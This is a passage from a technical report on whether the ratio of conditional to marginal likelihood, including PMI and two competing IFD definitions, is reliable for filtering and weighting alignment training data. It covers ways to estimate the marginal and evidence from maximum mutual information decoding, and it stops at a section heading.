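# Can the ratio of conditional to marginal likelihood be trusted for weighting alignment data?

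## What the ratio is and what it is meant to measure

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The conditional likelihood of an answer is its probability given the question that came before it. The marginal likelihood is its probability averaged over all the questions that might have come before it. The ratio of conditional to marginal likelihood is large when the question made the answer much more probable, and close to one when the answer would have been about as probable after other questions.

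Researchers use this ratio to sort alignment data, the examples on which developers train a model to follow instructions and behave as they intend. This training follows a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text in general. Alignment data comes in two main kinds. A prompt-response pair has a prompt (the query or instruction) and a response. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce the response given the prompt. A preference pair has one prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model chose over the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on preference pairs, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one without a separate model to grade responses.

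Someone with a score for every example can filter the data, keeping only some examples, or weight it, keeping them all but letting some count for more. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, do both with a score related to the ratio. They either keep a top fraction of the data, as little as 5 percent, or multiply each example's contribution to training by exp(λ × score), where λ sets how strongly the score counts. This kind of filter uses only the order of the scores, whereas the weights depend on their sizes. For example, squaring a set of positive scores would not affect which examples a top-5-percent filter keeps, but it would change nearly every weight.

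### Tokens, likelihood and loss

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, on the basis of all the tokens before it. The conditional likelihood of a response y after a prompt x is the product of these probabilities over the tokens of the response:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

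If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the likelihood of the response is their product, 0.36. For a response of several hundred tokens the product is tiny, so in practice one adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The natural logarithm of 0.36 is −1.02. The loss is minus the average log probability per token, here 1.02 / 3 = 0.34, and a lower loss means the model predicted the response better. SFT adjusts the model to lower this loss on the training responses. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (1.41 in the example). It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing between.

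The same model can score the response without the prompt. It then predicts each token from only the earlier tokens of the response, which are often enough. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) gives the example of a response that mentions a famous scientist and continues with "Albert". The model will predict "Einstein" next, whether the prompt asked for a famous scientist or for the person who proposed the theory of relativity.

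The marginal likelihood is strictly a sum over prompts, p(y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x), in which each prompt is weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can compute that sum over every possible prompt, and most published scores use the likelihood of y without a prompt instead.

### Pointwise mutual information

The logarithm of the ratio has a name of its own. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a prompt and a response is

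PMI(x; y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

where the probabilities are the true ones, for whatever process produces the prompts and responses. A model only has estimates of these probabilities, and the log-ratio one computes from a model is therefore an estimate of PMI.

To see how PMI behaves, suppose that in 100 exchanges the prompt "What is the capital of France?" occurs 40 times and "What is 7 times 8?" occurs 60 times. The only responses are "Paris", "56" and "Good question!".

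| Prompt | Response | Count | Conditional likelihood | Marginal likelihood | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris | 30 | 0.750 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Capital of France | 56 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.44 | −2.87 |
| Capital of France | Good question! | 9 | 0.225 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| 7 times 8 | Paris | 2 | 0.033 | 0.32 | −2.26 |
| 7 times 8 | 56 | 43 | 0.717 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 7 times 8 | Good question! | 15 | 0.250 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

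The matching answers have positive PMI and the mismatched ones have strongly negative PMI. "Good question!" scores close to zero after either prompt because it is about equally common after both. This low score for stock phrases is the measure's main appeal. Conditional likelihood alone would rank "Good question!" well above a mismatched answer and, in real data, above many good answers too, because stock phrases are easy to predict.

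PMI is symmetric. Both sides of the following identity equal the logarithm of p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)), where p(x, y) is the probability of the prompt and the response occurring together:

log p(y|x) / p(y) = log p(x|y) / p(x)

For "Paris" after the question about France, the left side is the logarithm of 0.75 / 0.32. On the right, p(x|y) is 0.9375, because 30 of the 32 occurrences of "Paris" followed that question, and p(x) is 0.40. Both fractions come to 2.34. The right side is perhaps easier to interpret, since it shows that PMI is high when a reader who had only the response could guess the prompt. Because p(x|y) cannot exceed one, PMI cannot exceed −log p(x), which is 0.92 for the question about France and 0.51 for the sum. "56" is nearly as reliable an answer as "Paris" but scores lower because its prompt is more common.

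PMI measures how strongly a prompt and a response are associated, not whether the response adds new information in the everyday sense. A verbatim copy of a prompt identifies that prompt almost perfectly, so p(x|y) is close to one and the PMI is close to its maximum. *PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026), which uses PMI to measure how engaged a speaker is in a dialogue, contradicts this definition when it claims that a response which merely copies the preceding text has low PMI because it adds nothing new.

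The average PMI over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information of prompts and responses. For the table, it is 0.39. Mutual information is never negative, even though individual PMI values can be, and it is zero only when responses are independent of prompts.

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, estimated this average for many public models, using the likelihood without a prompt as the marginal. On Tulu3, a public collection of prompts and responses, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.5, and a version of it fine-tuned on Tulu3 averaged 84.3. The average therefore depends on the model as well as the data. It can also rise when the responses become less probable given their prompts. A Llama 3.1 model averaged 97.3 after SFT, and its successor, after DPO, averaged 99.6, even though the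 mean log-likelihood of the responses with their prompts fell from −125.7 to −149.7. The log-ratio rose because the responses lost even more probability without their prompts than with them.

In the study of language, PMI was first computed from word counts. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, wanted an objective way to find words that belong together, partly to help dictionary makers, and took the formula from a 1961 definition by the information theorist Robert Fano. In 15 million words of news stories, the pair "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7 (using base-2 logarithms), while "doctor" followed by "with" scored 0.96, because "with" is common everywhere. They ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, because the score is unstable on small counts. Whole responses hardly ever occur twice, so their probabilities can't be estimated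 by counting, and the modern version takes them from a language model.

### Four forms of the score

Published work compares conditional and marginal likelihood in at least four ways, two of which share a name. In this report, L(y|x) is the loss on the response with the prompt, and L(y) is the loss on the response without it.

The summed difference is log p(y|x) − log p(y), added up over all the tokens of the response. This is PMI as defined above, except that it uses a stand-in for the marginal. *FedDQC* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses it, under the name Instruction-Response Alignment, to clean data that many separate owners hold and cannot pool. Long responses can reach higher scores because the difference is summed over tokens.

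The difference per token is L(y) − L(y|x), the summed difference divided by the number of tokens. Dividing removes the effect of adding up more terms, though other effects of length remain. Because the result is an average, it can hide how much the prompt's effect varies between tokens. Fu and colleagues measured the difference at each token in Alpaca-GPT-4, a collection of about 52,000 pairs. With the small model GPT-2 doing the scoring, the prompt changed the log probability by no more than 0.01 for about 22 percent of response tokens. With two larger models, the share was about 28 percent.

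The ratio of losses is L(y|x) / L(y). *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). IFD runs in the opposite direction from PMI, so a high IFD means that the prompt helped little. The paper divides by L(y) because a high L(y|x) may come from awkward text in the response rather than from a prompt that is hard to follow, and L(y) gives some measure of that awkwardness. The paper treats a score above one as a sign that the prompt and response do not belong together, and keeps the high-scoring examples among the rest.

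The ratio of perplexities is exp L(y|x) / exp L(y). Dividing exponentials subtracts their exponents, so, as Fu and colleagues show, this ratio equals exp(−(L(y) − L(y|x))). It therefore always ranks the data in the reverse order of the difference per token, L(y) − L(y|x). The ratio of losses has no such equivalence, so it matters which ratio is used. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes IFD as a comparison of "losses or perplexities" and then defines it with perplexities, as though the choice made no difference.

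The forms can disagree, as two invented responses show. Response A has 100 tokens and a loss of 0.5 with its prompt and 1.0 without it. Response B has 20 tokens and a loss of 2.0 with its prompt and 3.0 without it.

| Form | Response A | Response B | Which response depends more on its prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed difference | 50 | 20 | A |
| Difference per token | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| Ratio of losses | 0.50 | 0.67 | A |
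| Ratio of perplexities | 0.61 | 0.37 | B |

The summed difference and the difference per token disagree only because A is longer, but length plays no part in the disagreement between the ratio of losses and the ratio of perplexities. The ratio of losses equals 1 − (L(y) − L(y|x)) / L(y), so it depends on the share of the original loss that the prompt removed, which was half for A and a third for B. The ratio of perplexities depends on the absolute reduction, which was 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. Someone who follows the usual recipe and keeps the example with the higher IFD will therefore keep B under the 2023 definition and A under the 2024 one.

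Both forms of the ratio equal one when the prompt makes no difference to the loss, so a rule that discards every pair with an IFD of one or more discards the same pairs under either definition. Only the ranking of the remaining pairs can differ. The two rankings nearly coincide when all the responses are about equally hard to predict without a prompt, but they can diverge far more in a mixture of code, essays and one-word answers.

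Both definitions are in current use. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use the ratio of losses to select code examples for chip design. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, use the ratio of perplexities, as does *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), a study of how to build training datasets. Because both ratios are called IFD, findings about one can be applied to the other by mistake. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li and colleagues justify computing IFD with a small model by citing the later finding that small and large models largely agree on IFD scores. But that finding, from *Superfiltering*, is about the ratio of perplexities, and their own IFD is the ratio of losses. The finding may well hold for both, but someone would have to check.

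The ratio of perplexities is the better measure of dependence on the prompt because it is a function of estimated PMI per token. The ratio of losses is not a function of PMI, since it also depends on the starting loss. A prompt that lowers the loss by 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.50 if the loss started at 1.0 and 0.90 if it started at 5.0. The ratio of losses might still be better for choosing training data, but the definitions alone can't show which ratio leads to better training.

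### Dependence and usefulness

PMI describes how strongly a response depends on its prompt. People who select data want to know how much a model would improve if they trained it on a given pair. The ratio can be trusted for weighting alignment data only to the extent that it predicts this improvement. It may predict poorly because the scoring model's estimate of PMI is inaccurate, and even an exact PMI may be a poor guide to what is worth training on.

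Researchers who define the value of data directly do so by the results of training on it. *Instruction Mining* (2023) defines the quality of a collection by the loss that a model reaches on a separate set of good examples after training on the collection. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, holds that data has value only so far as it improves a model. The team fine-tuned the same base models separately on each of more than 120 collections and tested the results on 22 benchmarks. Usefulness in this sense depends heavily on the model being trained. When the team ranked the collections by how much they helped Qwen2.5 and then its successor Qwen3, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 for mathematics and −0.32 for general conversation. True PMI is the same whichever model is to be trained, so it could not have predicted both rankings for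 conversation.

A response can depend strongly on its prompt and still be bad training data. "The capital of France is Lyon" depends on its prompt almost as much as the correct answer does, but it is false and should not be used for training. A standard refusal can be useful even though its PMI is relatively low. Suppose that one prompt in ten asks for something harmful and that the developer wants the same polite sentence after every one of them and nowhere else. The PMI of that sentence with a harmful prompt is log(1 / 0.1), or 2.3, while a distinctive answer to a harmless prompt that occurs once in a million can reach 13.8. Ranking by PMI would put the refusals far down the list, though teaching the model to refuse may be the whole purpose of the data.

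People who use these scores disagree about which end of the scale marks better data. Du and colleagues treat strong dependence as a sign of relevant data that is easy to learn from, and train on it first. Li and colleagues discard pairs whose prompt gives no help, then prefer those whose prompt helps least, on the theory that the model still has something to learn from them. Both policies start from the same two losses, so the score cannot directly measure usefulness for both. Each policy might still suit its own data. Du and colleagues deliberately corrupted half of the examples in four of their collections, and preferring weak dependence is riskier where many pairs are wrong.

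Some direct evidence suggests that the two properties are only loosely connected. Han and Huang ranked two collections by IFD, then by how much each example lowered the IFD of related examples when placed in front of them as a demonstration. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10.1 percent of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4 percent on WizardLM, a collection of more elaborate prompts. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10 percent. Over the full lists the correlations were 0.39 and 0.26, so the rankings are related, but hardly at all at the top, which is the part a strict filter keeps. How much an example helps as a demonstration is only a proxy for how much it helps in training.

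*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) refined the prompts in a set of preference data. The mean IFD rose from 0.642 to 0.682, so on average the prompts helped less in predicting the responses. The model trained on the refined data nevertheless did better on most groups of test prompts, including fairly difficult ones. The refinement will also have changed other things about the prompts, so the weaker dependence may not have caused the improvement, but anyone judging the refinement by PMI would have rejected it.

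## Estimating the marginal likelihood

A language model can compute p(y|x) for one prompt in a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the model. It can't compute the marginal likelihood p(y) this way, because p(y) is the sum of p(y|x) over all possible prompts, each weighted by its frequency p(x). There are far too many prompts to sum over, and their frequencies are a property of the data, not the model. *PromptNCE* (2026), a method for estimating PMI by prompting a language model for probabilities, uses word association as an example. The PMI of the cue "shove" and the answer "push" depends partly on how often people answer "push" to "shove", which a model can estimate. It also depends on how often people answer "push" across all the cues in the dataset, and that varies with which cues the dataset contains.

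Prompt frequencies can change PMI substantially even when the conditional likelihoods stay the same. In the earlier table of 100 exchanges, 40 percent of the prompts asked for the capital of France, and "Paris" had a PMI of 0.85 with that prompt. If the share were 90 percent, with the same mix of answers to each question, the marginal likelihood of "Paris" would rise from 0.32 to 0.68 and its PMI would fall to 0.10. The PMI of "56" with its own prompt would rise from 0.49 to 2.03.

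Published scores therefore replace p(y) with a stand-in. This is usually the likelihood of the response with no prompt, after a short cue, averaged over a few other prompts, or under a second model trained only on responses.

### The reference marginal and the model marginal

Oyama and colleagues distinguish two marginals, which differ only in where the prompts come from:

- The reference marginal is the average of p(y|x) over prompts from a chosen collection, such as the dataset one wants to filter.
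- The model marginal is the average of p(y|x) over prompts that the model itself would write.

A chat model can write prompts because of its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *Magpie* (2024), a method for generating alignment data, splits the template into a part before the user's query and a part after it. Given only the first part, the model generates a query. Averaging the response's likelihood over many such queries would estimate the model marginal. Oyama and colleagues instead left the user's turn empty and scored the response after it, a practical proxy for the model marginal that takes less computation.

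For weighting a dataset, the reference marginal is the one to estimate, because the goal is to measure how much a response depends on its own prompt compared with the other prompts in the data. The prompts the model would generate are irrelevant to that. Oyama and colleagues point out that the log-ratio is a true PMI for the dataset's prompts only when the reference marginal is in the denominator.

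The collection of prompts also has to be specified, because it limits how high the score can go. PMI can't exceed −log p(x), so with 10,000 equally likely prompts it can be at most log 10,000, or 9.2. The average for Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 pairs from Tulu3 was 78.5, with the marginal estimated with an empty prompt. An average that high is impossible if the reference collection is the dataset itself, but possible if it is everything people might ask, since the exact wording of a long prompt is extremely improbable.

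### The empty prompt

The empty-prompt score means different things for different models. A base model, which has only learned to predict text in general, treats a response with nothing before it as the opening of a document. A chat model with its template receives a user's turn that contains nothing. Li and colleagues take the loss on the response alone as a measure of how hard the response is in itself. That would be right if removing the prompt changed nothing else, but it also puts the response in an unusual position. The effect on the score is easy to separate:

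log p(y|x) / p(y|empty) = log p(y|x) / p_ref(y) + log p_ref(y) / p(y|empty)

The left side is the computed score, and the last term is its error. The error depends only on the response. It probably varies between responses, so it can change their ranking, whereas a constant error would only raise every score by the same amount. For example, "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants..." could open an encyclopedia article, but "Yes, but only if you..." hardly ever opens a document. With a base model, removing the prompt would tend to reduce the likelihood of the conversational response more, making that response appear to depend more on the prompt.

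The error can have either sign for a single response, but its average can't be negative when the responses follow the reference marginal. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) reviews the general result that replacing p(y) with a stand-in distribution overstates the average PMI by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. This divergence measures how poorly the stand-in predicts samples from p(y). A stand-in that predicts real responses better therefore has a smaller average error, and one can compare two stand-ins this way without knowing p(y).

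The empty prompt is more doubtful for chat models, because developers train them to respond to prompts. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models near-empty inputs such as "Let's think step by step." Inside a chat template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted, which leaves less probability for ordinary responses. If a model put 99 percent of its probability on such questions and otherwise behaved normally, the log-probability of every ordinary response would fall by log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Because this loss is the same for every response, it wouldn't affect a ranking by the summed difference, but it would affect a ranking by the difference per token, adding 0.46 to the score of a 10-token response and only 0.01 to that of a 400-token response.

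Without the template, models write about some subjects more often than others. Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts from 16 models, using 36 neutral openings and no template. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, wrote about programming or mathematics in more than half of its texts and about religion in fewer than 0.05 percent. For DeepSeek's models, the share for religion was 4.6 percent. If the two families differed only in how often they wrote about religion, the log-probability of a religious text would be at least 4.5 nats lower under GPT-OSS than under DeepSeek's models. That difference is large for a one-line answer but small compared with the average scores of 70 to 110 nats that Oyama and colleagues reported on Tulu3.

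A worse possibility is that an unfamiliar blank disturbs the prediction of every token. Researchers have measured this effect in speech recognition. A recognizer estimates the probability of words given audio, and engineers often subtract an estimate of the words' marginal log probability from its log so they can add a better language model trained on more text. A simple way to estimate the marginal is to zero out the vector that carries the audio to the part of the system that predicts words. *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with trained replacements for the missing audio on held-out transcripts.

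| Network that processes the audio | Perplexity with blank input | Perplexity with trained replacements |
|---|---|---|
| BLSTM (an older recurrent design) | 387 | 235–266 |
| Transformer | 6,247 | 428–528 |
| Conformer | 3,271 | 463–563 |

For the Transformer, the difference between the blank and the best replacement is log(6,247 / 428), or 2.7 nats per token. For the BLSTM it is 0.5. The BLSTM's vectors take values between −1 and 1, spread evenly around zero, so a vector of zeros is not unusual for it. How badly a blank performs thus depends on how closely it resembles what the model saw in training. A base language model is trained on many texts with nothing before them, so a chat model with an empty user turn is a closer analogy to the Transformer's blank.

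The blank-input estimate also improved speech recognition only slightly. For the Transformer trained on Librispeech, a collection of read audiobooks, subtracting this estimate lowered the word error rate from 7.06 to 6.98 percent, while the trained estimates lowered it to between 6.51 and 6.71 percent. The trained estimate with the best perplexity did not give the lowest error rate, so perplexity on responses is probably more reliable for identifying a poor estimate, such as the blank-input one, than for choosing among good ones.

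Oyama and colleagues made the closest thing to a direct comparison for language models. They computed the average score of 26 models on 9,691 pairs from Tulu3, estimating the marginal once with the empty prompt and once by averaging over ten prompts taken from other pairs. Across the models, the two average scores had a correlation of 0.81, or 0.69 by rank. This supports using the empty prompt to compare models, which was their purpose. It is weaker evidence for comparing pairs, since errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a model's average. Both scores also contain the same log p(y|x), so they would correlate to some extent even if the two marginals were unrelated. In addition, 15 of the 26 models are variants of Llama 3 8B from one research group. Oyama and colleagues warn that the correlation does not show that the two marginals agree.

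One should compute both likelihoods with the same template, as Oyama and colleagues did, because the template alone changes what a model is likely to write. When Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, the answers mostly called time a river or a weaver if the template was used, and were far more varied without it. A fixed copy of the model is also safer than a hosted one, which can change between measurements. *Prompting the Unknown* reports that in late 2023 GPT-4 answered an empty prompt with texts on subjects as different as travel to Mars and silence among police officers, and that its behavior later changed, possibly because OpenAI had fine-tuned it or added safeguards.

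Using a base model as the scoring model avoids the empty user's turn. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which measures the diversity of responses, gives another reason to use one: a chat model may assign systematically different probabilities to text that follows or violates its alignment training. This shift cancels in a log-ratio if it is the same with and without the prompt. It won't cancel for refusals, because the model has learned to give them after some prompts and not others.

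### A short domain cue

A cue is a few words that indicate the kind of text to expect without revealing the prompt, such as "Answer:" or "Reply to a customer's question:". The likelihood of a response after the cue measures how common the response is among texts of that kind. Domain-conditional PMI, a method for ranking answers, uses this likelihood as its denominator. Using a cue requires no more passes than using an empty prompt, and a response follows a cue more naturally.

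The score then measures what the prompt adds beyond the cue. If the cue is "A Python function:", the score leaves out the effect of requesting Python. This is right if every prompt in the dataset requests Python, since the reference marginal would then consist of Python too. In a mixture of code and conversation, the score would understate how much the code depends on its prompts, and the conversational responses would need a different cue.

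A cue that looks neutral can still favor some subjects. In Kwon and Zou's experiments, openings in the style of "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming. Changing the wording within a style made no substantial difference, so the style of the cue should be chosen more carefully than its exact words.

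One can also build the cue from the data. *PromptNCE* puts four example pairs from the target dataset into the request for the marginal, along with a random selection of possible answers. These show the model the subject and style of the dataset, but it still has to guess how often each answer occurs. The effort may be worthwhile, because in some of the paper's settings most of the variation in PMI between pairs came from the marginal.

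### Averaging over other prompts

The averaged-prompt marginal follows the definition of p(y) more closely. One takes K other prompts, computes the likelihood of the response after each, and averages:

score = log p(y|x) − log [ (p(y|x₁) + … + p(y|x_K)) / K ]

Oyama and colleagues took the other prompts from the dataset at random. Kadasi and colleagues had a language model write four alternative instructions for each example, without showing it the response. Many of their examples consist of an instruction and an input, such as a passage to summarize, and the alternatives keep the input. For these examples, the denominator estimates how likely the response is given the input, averaged over instructions one might give about it, so the ratio measures only what the instruction adds. With random prompts, the ratio would also include the effect of the input.

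The method is weak because a few prompts, often just one, determine the average. Suppose a response has a log-likelihood of −90 nats after its own prompt, and −100, −120, −150 and −160 after four alternatives. Its likelihood after the first alternative is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times its likelihood after the second, so the last three add almost nothing to the sum. The log of the average is −100 − log 4, or about −101.4.

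| Denominator | Its logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the four alternatives | −101.4 | 11.4 |
| The same without the alternative at −100 | −121.1 | 31.1 |
| The four alternatives and the true prompt | −91.6 | 1.6 |
| Average of the four log-likelihoods, by mistake | −132.5 | 42.5 |

Removing one alternative nearly triples the score. With K alternatives, the score lies between the true prompt's log-likelihood lead over the strongest alternative and that lead plus log K. For four alternatives, log K is only 1.4, so the score is close to a comparison with that one alternative.

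Easy alternatives therefore inflate the score. An alternative is easy when it is so unrelated to the response that nobody would confuse it with the true prompt. It adds almost nothing to the sum but still counts in K. Kadasi and colleagues name repetitive, implausible or overly generic alternatives as a reason their score may overestimate how specific a response is. Random prompts from a broad dataset are mostly easy.

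Even when prompts are drawn at random from the right distribution, the estimated log marginal can be far too low. Suppose one prompt in a thousand gives the response a log-likelihood of −90, and all the others give −150. The true log marginal is −90 − log 1,000, or −96.9, so the PMI with a favorable prompt is 6.9. A random sample of ten prompts misses all the favorable ones 99 percent of the time, and the estimated PMI is then 60. When the sample does include one, the estimate is usually 2.3. The estimate of p(y) is correct on average, but its logarithm is usually far too low. Even a sample of 1,000 would miss every favorable prompt 37 percent of the time. Oyama and colleagues estimated the reference marginal with a ten-prompt average, which is open to the same error.

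Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) face a related problem in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, where they sample responses from random prompts to train a model. They treat a response written without any information about the user as a sample from the average over all users, and note that a single random user gives only a coarse approximation. If the model's probabilities came from one consistent joint distribution, the response written without user information would be an exact sample from that average, and using an empty prompt to estimate the marginal likelihood would be justified. But a language model's probabilities need not be consistent in this way.

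Including the true prompt in the average makes the score stable but also caps it. The average over K prompts is at least p(y|x) / K, so the ratio is at most K and the score at most log K. With the four alternatives above, K is 5 and the cap is 1.61. The score is 1.61 to two decimal places whether the response's log-likelihood under the closest alternative is −100 or −120, so every pair whose true prompt has a clear lead over the alternatives gets practically the same score. A score of 11.4 would require at least 89,000 prompts.

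Poole and colleagues show that the two versions are bounds on mutual information, which is the average PMI. If the conditional likelihoods are correct, including the true prompt gives an average at or below the true value, and leaving it out gives one at or above it. Both versions use the same forward passes, so computing both requires no extra passes. A wide gap between the averages means that K is too small. The bounds hold only on average and are not guaranteed for a single pair.

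Kadasi and colleagues also tried a variant of their score that keeps only the hard alternatives, the candidate prompts after which the response is most likely, and includes the true prompt in the denominator. This prevents easy alternatives from inflating the score. But choosing prompts by how well they predict the response means that the denominator overestimates the average likelihood by design. The score therefore measures how much better the true prompt predicts the response than strong alternatives do, rather than PMI, though it may still be useful for selecting data.

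### A second model trained without prompts

If training is feasible, the marginal can be learned directly by fine-tuning a model on the dataset's responses with the prompts removed. The model learns how common each kind of response is in this dataset, including its stock phrases and usual openings. The null model in pointwise V-information, a measure of how much an input helps a given type of model predict the output, is trained this way.

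The model must not score responses it was trained on, since it may have memorized them, which would raise the marginal and lower the score. To avoid this, one can split the data in half, train a model on each half, and score each half with the model trained on the other. The model that supplies p(y|x) also needs fine-tuning on the same data. Otherwise only the model without prompts has learned the dataset's style, and the score mixes the effect of that difference in training with the effect of the prompt.

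*Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models* (2021) froze the whole speech recognizer and trained only a tiny network to fill in for the missing audio. The network was kept small to stop it from becoming a language model itself. Speech research still uses this estimate, for example in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026). Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training a single vector that stays the same at every step. With the Transformer, this reduced perplexity from 6,247 to 528, a gain of 2.5 nats per token, compared with 2.7 for their best method. The equivalent for a language model would be to replace the prompt with a short trained prefix and freeze everything else. The conditional and marginal likelihoods would then come from the same model.

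### Choosing a stand-in

Every method needs one forward pass per pair for p(y|x). The costs below come on top of that.

| Stand-in | What it measures | Extra passes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Likelihood as the start of a document, or after a blank user's turn | 1 |
| Domain cue | Likelihood among texts of the kind the cue suggests | 1 |
| Average over K prompts | Mostly the likelihood after the closest of the K prompts | K |
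| Model trained on responses | Likelihood among the dataset's responses | 1, plus training |

For 10,000 pairs, using the empty prompt adds 10,000 forward passes, and using ten random prompts adds 100,000. Running every response after every prompt would take 100 million. Passes with non-empty prompts are also longer because the model has to process the prompt, although with a fixed set of K prompts it can process each one once and reuse the result. Using a model to write alternative prompts takes still more compute. Kadasi and colleagues scored with models of about a billion parameters but used 12-billion-parameter models to write the instructions. Training a stand-in takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes per response for each pass over the data.

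Comparing several prompts for the same response doesn't require a marginal, because p(y) is the same for all of them and cancels. The empty prompt is a reasonable choice for a low-compute filter that discards pairs whose prompt doesn't help. Its error inflates the score on average, so a pair that still shows no dependence probably has none. High scores are less reliable, and a cue is better for ranking pairs within a single domain.

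Weights need the most accurate marginal because, unlike filters, they depend on the size of each score. With the formula exp(λ × score) and λ = 0.1, leaving out one alternative in the example would raise the score from 11.4 to 31.1 and multiply the pair's weight by about seven. The safest options are a model trained on responses or an average over enough prompts that the two bounds are close.

Before scoring a whole dataset, one can compare candidate estimators on a few hundred held-out responses and prefer the one that gives them the highest average log-likelihood. The comparison is fair only if the estimators use nothing about the particular prompt-response pair. This rules out averages that include the true prompt, alternative prompts that share its input, and alternative prompts chosen because they predict the response well.

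## Ranking answers to one prompt: evidence from decoding and answer scoring

Researchers used the ratio to choose among several responses to one prompt years before anyone used it to filter training data. Some wanted a chatbot to give better replies, and others wanted to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. These experiments give fairly clear evidence on whether a high ratio marks a good response, since a multiple-choice test has an answer key. But they test something easier than data weighting, because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

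### Maximum mutual information decoding

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into a response, ordinarily by searching for the one with the highest conditional likelihood. In early neural dialogue models, this produced very dull conversation. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and gave it the prompt "How old are you?" The top response was "I don't know.", with an average log probability of −0.79 per token, against −1.64 for "Twenty-five." The same response ranked first for a prompt asking its name. Only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but that is a lot for a single phrase when most specific responses are rare.

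Their remedy, maximum mutual information decoding, gives each candidate the score

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and with λ = 1 it is the log-ratio. Bayes' rule turns it into a second form, after one drops a term that is the same for every candidate:

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

The two forms are mathematically equal but lead to different procedures. A decoder can apply the subtraction token by token, with a language model supplying p(y). The second form needs a finished response, because another model has to predict the prompt from it. Li, Galley and colleagues therefore generated a long list of candidates with ordinary decoding and reranked it.

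They tested each on Twitter conversations and film scripts. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with human-written replies. Variety is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the number of words generated.

| Method | Twitter BLEU | Twitter variety | Film BLEU | Film variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Subtraction | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
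| Reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Reranking helped the film model less because its candidates were already dull. Four stock sentences made up 32 percent of that model's ordinary responses.

Human judges also preferred the reranked Twitter responses to the ordinary ones. However, the researchers told the judges to prefer specific responses over generic ones, and chose the test conversations partly for having interesting replies. So the experiment is better evidence that the ratio finds specific responses than that it finds good ones. Judges separately rated the overall quality of the reranked responses 3.84 out of 5, but did not rate the ordinary ones this way.

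Subtracting log p(y) penalizes fluent text as well as dull text, because log p(y) is high for both. Three invented responses to "How old are you?" show the effect.

| Response | log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −6 | −5 | −6 | −3.5 | −1 |
| Twenty-five. | −9 | −13 | −9 | −2.5 | 4 |
| Twenty age the of. | −40 | −48 | −40 | −16 | 8 |

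The dull response ranks first without subtraction, the sensible one with half subtraction and the garbled one with full subtraction. Any λ below one should protect against garbled text, because such text loses more from its low conditional likelihood than it gains from the subtraction. Li, Galley and colleagues still got ungrammatical responses, which they solved by subtracting only over the first few words. Those words largely determine the rest of the response, and most of the ungrammatical passages came later, where the prompt had less influence. Reranking mostly avoids the problem because the candidates are already grammatical, but it can still favor odd responses. In their published examples, "Blue!" was the top corrected response to "What is your name?"

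A score with partial subtraction is a mixture, (1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ × log-ratio. When this score works, part of the reason is the conditional likelihood term, which keeps garbled text from ranking high. Ranking training data by the log-ratio alone removes that protection and would put the garbled response at the top of the dataset.

### Surface form competition

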